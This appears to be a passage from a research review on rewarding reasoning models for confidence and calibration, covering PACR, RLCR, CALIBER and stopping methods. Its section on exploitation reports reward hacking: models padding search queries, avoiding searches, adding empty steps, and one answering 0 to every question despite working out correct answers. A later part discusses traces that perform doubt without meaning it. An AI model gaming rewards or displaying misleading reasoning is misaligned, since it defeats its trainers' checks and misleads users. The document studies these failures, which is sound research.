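PACR follows only the probability of the correct answer. If that probability is close to zero, PACR can't distinguish a model that has no idea from one that is sure of a wrong answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a measure that can in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*. After each step, they have the model give several tentative answers and calculate two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability it gives to the correct answer (A), and how certain it is of whatever it answers (B). The step potential is

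Φ = 1.5AB + 0.5A − B.

The potential is 1 when the model is fully confident in the correct answer, −1 when it is fully confident in a wrong one, and about 0 when it is unsure. A model that loses confidence in a wrong answer can therefore raise its potential by about 1 before it finds the right one. Under PACR, the same loss of confidence would earn no reward unless the correct answer also became more probable.

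Their method rewards steps that raise the potential and penalises those that do relatively badly. It also reduces the credit for steps that come after the potential has passed 0.9, because by then the model has usually solved the problem and is only checking. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method raised average accuracy over six tests to 63.9%, compared with 62.4% for similar training without it, and shortened responses by about 14%. When the researchers ignored the model's certainty and used only the probability of the correct answer, accuracy was 62.4%, the same as without the method. That version is the closest to PACR, although it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms.

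Wu and colleagues were also concerned about models that find the right answer and then abandon it. In the original model, 8.1% of wrong responses to AIME problems had earlier passed a potential of 0.9. Their training reduced this to 2.7%, so discouraging models from abandoning correct answers can help. The figure doesn't show whether the model also made fewer useful corrections.

A related problem is that a step can raise the probability of several answers at once. If a model works out that the answer must be a whole number, the probabilities of 12 and 15 may both rise. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) subtract the average gain for a set of wrong answers from the gain for the correct one, so such a step gets a low score. They found these scores noisy early in a solution, when the model is still far from any answer, and got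 slightly better results by using completed solutions to score the first step.

### How models exploit rewards for progress

IG-Search provides the clearest case of a model exploiting a confidence reward. If every word in a query earns the full bonus, a longer query earns more in total. Without a correction for length, the model began writing abnormally long queries, and average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.8%. Liang and colleagues fixed this by dividing the bonus by the query's length. The model responded similarly to full penalties when it avoided searching, since a model that never searches can't lose points for a bad search.

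Ignoring falls in confidence creates another loophole. In the trace with a dip, the gains add up to 4.9 if the fall counts as zero, compared with 2.9 for the steady trace. A model could get more reward by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence, like the robot walking back and forth. Auzina and colleagues make this less rewarding by penalising repeated questions and long games.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the same loophole in a reward for progress on multi-step tasks. The reward limits how much credit a model can lose at once, so a model could earn 0.3 points by undoing a completed part of the task and then repairing it. The researchers didn't see models doing this, and in their records only 0.4% of turns in one environment and 3.3% to 5% in another lost any credit.

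Models can also exploit step rewards by adding steps that contribute nothing. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a program rewarded each sentence that was faithful to a source text, and the model learned to write correct sentences that added no information. That reward didn't measure confidence. Dense PACR would give such sentences no gain of their own, but the sparse version would count each one as a success if it slightly raised the probability of the correct answer.

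Yoon and colleagues report no exploitation of PACR. Its small weight and the separate reward for correctness both limit what a model could gain by exploiting it. The answer key also matters, because it prevents a model from earning the reward by becoming confident in an arbitrary answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that was trained on science questions without a key and rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. The model learned to answer 0 to every question, which made all its attempts agree. In two of the paper's examples, it worked out the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave 0 as its final answer.

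## Other targets for a reasoning model's confidence

PACR rewards a rise in the probability of the correct answer. Most other targets researchers could choose don't require confidence to move in a particular direction.

| Target | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Human trajectories | Confidence that moves as people's does on similar problems |
| Calibration of the final answer | A stated confidence that matches the chance of being right |
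| Calibration before and after thinking | A good forecast of success at the start and a good judgment of the answer at the end |
| Unpredictable updates | Beliefs whose later direction no one could predict from where they began |
| Well-timed stopping | Thinking for as long as the likely benefit exceeds the cost |

### The case for copying people

The best argument for human trajectories is that people reason well with little time and memory. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) notes that people's errors disappoint psychologists, but the range of problems people can solve efficiently impresses computer scientists. It attributes both the errors and the efficiency to limited computing resources.

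Standard probability theory has little to say about such limits. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), an online copy of an older paper, points out that classical rationality assumes enough computing power to find the best action. Resource-rational analysis drops this assumption. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as treating limited thinking as the best available under constraints, instead of as a failure to be rational. The reasoner chooses the computation c that maximises

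expected value of the best action after c − cost of c.

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and each minute of thought subtracts 1. A person should think for another minute if it would raise the chance of being right from 60% to 63%, an expected gain of 3 points, but should stop if it would raise the chance only from 97% to 97.5%, an expected gain of half a point.

Some apparent errors may be worthwhile trade-offs by this standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of acting from habit, which avoids the effort of planning when time is short. People's willingness to accept lower confidence after a long search might be another.

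Human patterns of confidence might also be easier for users to read. People have a lifetime of practice in judging when someone sounds unsure, and they could apply it to a model that hesitated in the same places. Misleading signals harm users. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* argues that a model that claims 95% certainty but is right half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users get no warning to seek a second opinion.

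Models already share some human patterns, perhaps because they learned from human text. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer, even after controlling for question length. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports a similar but weak relationship on visual puzzles, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

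### Why a description is not a standard

Resource-rational analysis began as a way to explain behaviour. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how it includes the costs of thinking in a person's goals, so that behaviour that looks poor at first can turn out to serve those goals. This helps scientists narrow down their hypotheses. But a habit that suits someone with a small memory and a deadline may be bad for a system with neither. Explaining why the handicappers grew more confident without becoming more accurate wouldn't make their confidence correct.

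Human confidence also depends on cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. A model that copied people's ratings on the bat-and-ball problem would learn to be confident in the wrong answer, 10 cents. The human data are too sparse to show how confidence should change over a reasoning trace of several thousand words.

The drawbacks of thinking longer also differ between people and models. *AI for Mathematics* (2023) questions whether mathematical AI should imitate human constraints, since computers calculate quickly, don't tire and don't share the limits of human working memory. It also gives the counterargument that limits may help people by making them choose carefully which problems to work on. Longer thinking still has drawbacks for a model; for example, it uses electricity and keeps the user waiting. The principle of weighing benefits against drawbacks therefore applies to models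 too, but the trajectory it produces in people may not.

In Wang's comparison, people who solved a visual puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed the same one, whereas models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Wang suggests that people give up when progress looks unlikely, while models keep going. The evidence for models is less direct because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison within a puzzle is between different models. On a third task, about relations between things, the pattern for models depended on how Wang analyzed the results.

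### Paying for honest probabilities

Calibration gives a target that doesn't depend on how people think. To reward it, researchers use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring confidence that gives the best expected result to a reasoner who reports the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is p and the reasoner reports q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

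If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected squared-error loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Overstating or understating confidence by the same amount increases the expected loss equally.

The score also rewards knowing which answers are right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and says 70% for every answer. If it could instead identify half of its answers as certain and say 40% for the rest, it would still be calibrated, but its expected loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.12.

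Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, examines its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. It then receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. Without the first term, a model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, the expected reward for an honest report works out at p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

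Damani and colleagues prove that a model keeps its incentive to answer correctly if the scoring rule is suitably bounded, as the Brier score is. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit, and it can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest one. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

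Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One or both of the relevant paragraphs had been removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score on the training task | 0.37 | 0.21 |
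| Average accuracy on six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Average calibration error on six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The first model's calibration error and Brier score both equal its error rate, as they would if it reported 100% confidence every time. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so RLCR was only modestly better than that model at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is also still large.

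The reward reduced calibration error more than the instruction to consider uncertainty did. Asking the first model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers left the analysis out.

### Confidence before and after thinking

RLCR scores confidence once, after the answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a model's confidence before thinking concerns a different question, because at that point the model can estimate only how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached.

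Their method therefore has the model state its confidence as a percentage before and after thinking, and scores each percentage against its own target. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and five succeed. The target before thinking is 62.5% in all eight attempts. The target after thinking is 100% in the five successful attempts and 0% in the other three. The model's reward falls in proportion to the squared distance between each percentage and its target, and the model also earns a reward for correctness.

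These targets fit the martingale property. The claim "my answer will be right" stays fixed throughout, and the targets after thinking average 62.5%, the same as the target before thinking. On average, a model that met the targets would become more confident when it was right and less confident when it was wrong, while its overall average would stay the same.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They also retrained versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. The table shows calibration error, followed by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance is 50% when confidence is uninformative.

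| | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.211, 50% | 0.162, 53% |
| Confidence before thinking only | 0.070, 68% | 0.023, 51% |
| RLCR | 0.092, 75% | 0.029, 81% |
| CALIBER | 0.028, 81% | 0.022, 80% |

Calibration error alone isn't enough to judge a model's confidence, because a model can keep it low by giving its average success rate every time. The larger model trained only on confidence before thinking has almost the lowest calibration error in the table, but its confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

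Models trained with CALIBER were less accurate than those trained with the correctness reward alone, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger. The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same problems they report these results on, so all the methods probably look a little better than they are.

To test whether the pairing matters, they swapped the two targets. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version of the smaller model had slightly lower calibration error than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028). On three unfamiliar sets of questions, CALIBER had lower error at both model sizes. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the larger model's error was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.143 with the targets swapped. But on a set of obscure factual questions, the larger CALIBER model was still far too confident, with about 5% of its answers right and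 a calibration error of 0.399.

Thinking moved the smaller model's confidence slightly in the right direction. On unfamiliar questions, its stated confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Updates no one could predict

A model could also learn to avoid predictable changes in belief, which the Martingale Score measures. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also uses the score to test for overreaction, which makes the score negative.

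In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. A model learns nothing new about the question from its own answers, so its belief should stay the same on average. In one example, the average belief drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers trained the model's early predictions to match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift.

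The effect on calibration was mixed. When Llama-3.1-8B first saw five of its own sample answers, its calibration error was lower on all three sets than when the researchers simply asked the question. With one sample answer, the error was higher on two of the three. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a model whose confidence stayed at 90% throughout would satisfy the property whether or not 90% was accurate. They also warn that their method steadies beliefs whether or not they are correct.

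Applying this target to reasoning would also require choosing carefully what confidence refers to. When thinking helps, confidence measured by cutting off the trace tends to rise, as it does in PACR. Penalising that rise would discourage useful reasoning. CALIBER avoids the problem by asking the model at the start how likely it is to succeed after thinking.

### Knowing when to stop

Resource rationality suggests training a model to stop reasoning at the right time. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overlong reasoning as a failure to weigh the expected benefit of more computation against the resources it uses. Models don't seem to do this well unaided. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models dividing a fixed number of tokens among problems adjust only weakly for how many points each problem is worth. *Does Your Reasoning Model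 Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain information about when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it.

A model can stop too early if it considers only the value of the next step. The urn reasoner's second draw doesn't improve her accuracy on its own, but it makes a third draw useful. Likewise, a step that only raises a doubt may have no value until the model follows it up.

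Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, measured when further reasoning helps. They cut 480 traces from the model Nemotron-Nano-8B just before each "Wait", made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to that answer. They compared this trial answer with the one at the end of the full trace. They scored the gain from continuing as 1 if a wrong answer became right, −1 if a right answer became wrong, and 0 otherwise.

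The average gain was largest when confidence was low and close to zero when it was high. Yet the model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after first reaching 95% confidence. The average gain can be near zero even if the model corrects some wrong answers, because it can also change right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then trained four models to predict these confidence values. At each cut, they added an unfinished sentence about confidence in the answer so far, and the model learned to complete it with the right percentage. They did not reward short reasoning or use an answer key. In normal use, the model receives no request for its confidence and no instruction to stop.

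The models nevertheless used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across five tests of mathematics, science and coding, and their average accuracy changed by no more than about one point. By comparison, a rule that stopped Nemotron's reasoning once confidence was high halved its token use but cut its average accuracy from 64.1% to 48.7%.

The content of the training signal seems to matter. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence values among the cuts, the savings disappeared. Teaching the models whether each trial answer was correct also worked poorly. One model used 5.9% more tokens than before, and the other used 2.9% fewer.

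It is less clear why learning to report confidence changes behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that strengthening one model's internal confidence signal made the model decline fewer questions, and weakening the signal made it decline more. It also found that stated confidence and answer probabilities each capture only part of this signal. Training on one of these measures might therefore sharpen the signal that controls stopping, though Hosseini and colleagues' results don't establish this.

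Their target is the model's own confidence, which can be wrong. A model that is 97% sure of a wrong answer learns to report 97%, and if confidence leads it to stop reasoning, it may do so before finding the error.

### One trace under each target

Suppose a model is working on a problem whose answer is 15. It first favours 12, then notices that 12 contradicts one of the conditions, and finally derives 15.

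| Point in the trace | Probability of 12 (wrong) | Probability of 15 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% |
| After an argument for 12 | 80% | 10% |
| After the contradiction | 30% | 20% |
| After a new derivation | 3% | 95% |

A reward for copying people's confidence would depend on which people the researchers chose. On Bago and De Neys's base-rate problems, people kept wrong answers far more often than they corrected them, so a model that matched them would mostly keep the wrong answer, 12. A reward for copying an averaged confidence curve that only rises would directly penalise the moment of doubt, when confidence falls from 80% to 30%.

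RLCR doesn't reward the doubt separately, but the doubt affects the reward the model can get. If the model stopped before the contradiction and answered 12 at 80%, it would get −0.64. If it stopped just after the contradiction and answered 12 at 30%, it would get −0.09. If it finished and answered 15 at 95%, it would get almost 1. CALIBER treats the end of the trace in the same way, and its other target applies only to the forecast at the start, so neither method sets a target for how confidence should change in between.

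This fall alone doesn't show whether the model meets the martingale target. If the model's 80% beliefs are sound and it eventually learns the answer each time, its confidence should fall to zero in a fifth of those cases. A model whose confidence never fell from 80% would miss the target over many problems, even though each trace looked steady.

Under the stopping target, the doubt is a reason to continue, because more thought is likely to help when confidence is 30%. A model that considers 80% good enough would stop one step earlier and never find the contradiction, which is the greater danger. Hosseini and colleagues' training would reward the model for reporting 80% and then 30%, since those are its actual probabilities. PACR would reward the doubt only because the probability of 15 happened to double.

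Finlay and colleagues propose extending their method to more points in a trace. One way would be to ask the model at each point how likely its currently favoured answer is to be right, and score its reply with the Brier score. When the model began to doubt its wrong answer, 12, the loss would fall from 0.64 to 0.09. If 12 had been right, the same doubt would have raised the loss from 0.04 to 0.49. Over many problems, the model could do well only by doubting when the evidence justified it.

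### When doubt becomes part of the performance

Doubt in a trace is useful to a reader only if it appears more often when something is wrong. This is sometimes true of current models. In Wang's visual puzzles, failed traces contained 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "actually" per 1,000 characters than successful traces of similar length. On the relational task, failed traces were more repetitive instead.

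Rewarding traces for looking thoughtful could remove this information. Suppose half of a model's traces are wrong, and doubt appears in 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. A trace that expresses doubt is then wrong two times in three. If training rewards visible doubt and recovery until 90% of both kinds contain it, a doubtful trace is wrong only half the time, the same rate as for all traces. Rewarding traces for sounding steadily more certain could also remove the information, by eliminating doubt from right and wrong traces alike.

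Rewards based on measured confidence are harder to earn with wording alone, but they can still favour a particular pattern of confidence over a trace. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) penalise models for settling on an answer too early. They cut each trace at six evenly spaced points, from the start to the end, and measure how often the model then gives the correct answer. They multiply the six values by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, add the results, and subtract a multiple of the total from the trace's training score.

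The method is meant to reward gradual growth. A steady climb from 0% to 100% gives a bonus of 0.7, before scaling. But a trace that stays at 0% for the first three points and at 100% for the last three gets 0.9, the maximum. A trace that has the right answer from the start gets no bonus. The formula therefore favours a sudden, late discovery, and a model might earn a larger bonus by delaying an answer it could have given at once.

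Accuracy on a hard arithmetic game still rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and another model judged a smaller share of the traces to contain logical flaws. When the researchers planted a misleading hint in competition problems, the model mentioned it in 22.2% of traces, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training. So shaping a trajectory doesn't always make a trace less informative, although most traces still didn't mention the hint.

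A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, more directly helps keep a stated percentage informative, because a model's score would get worse if it began to state the same confidence in right and wrong answers. The rule doesn't score the rest of the trace, where the model could still write "wait" regardless of its confidence.
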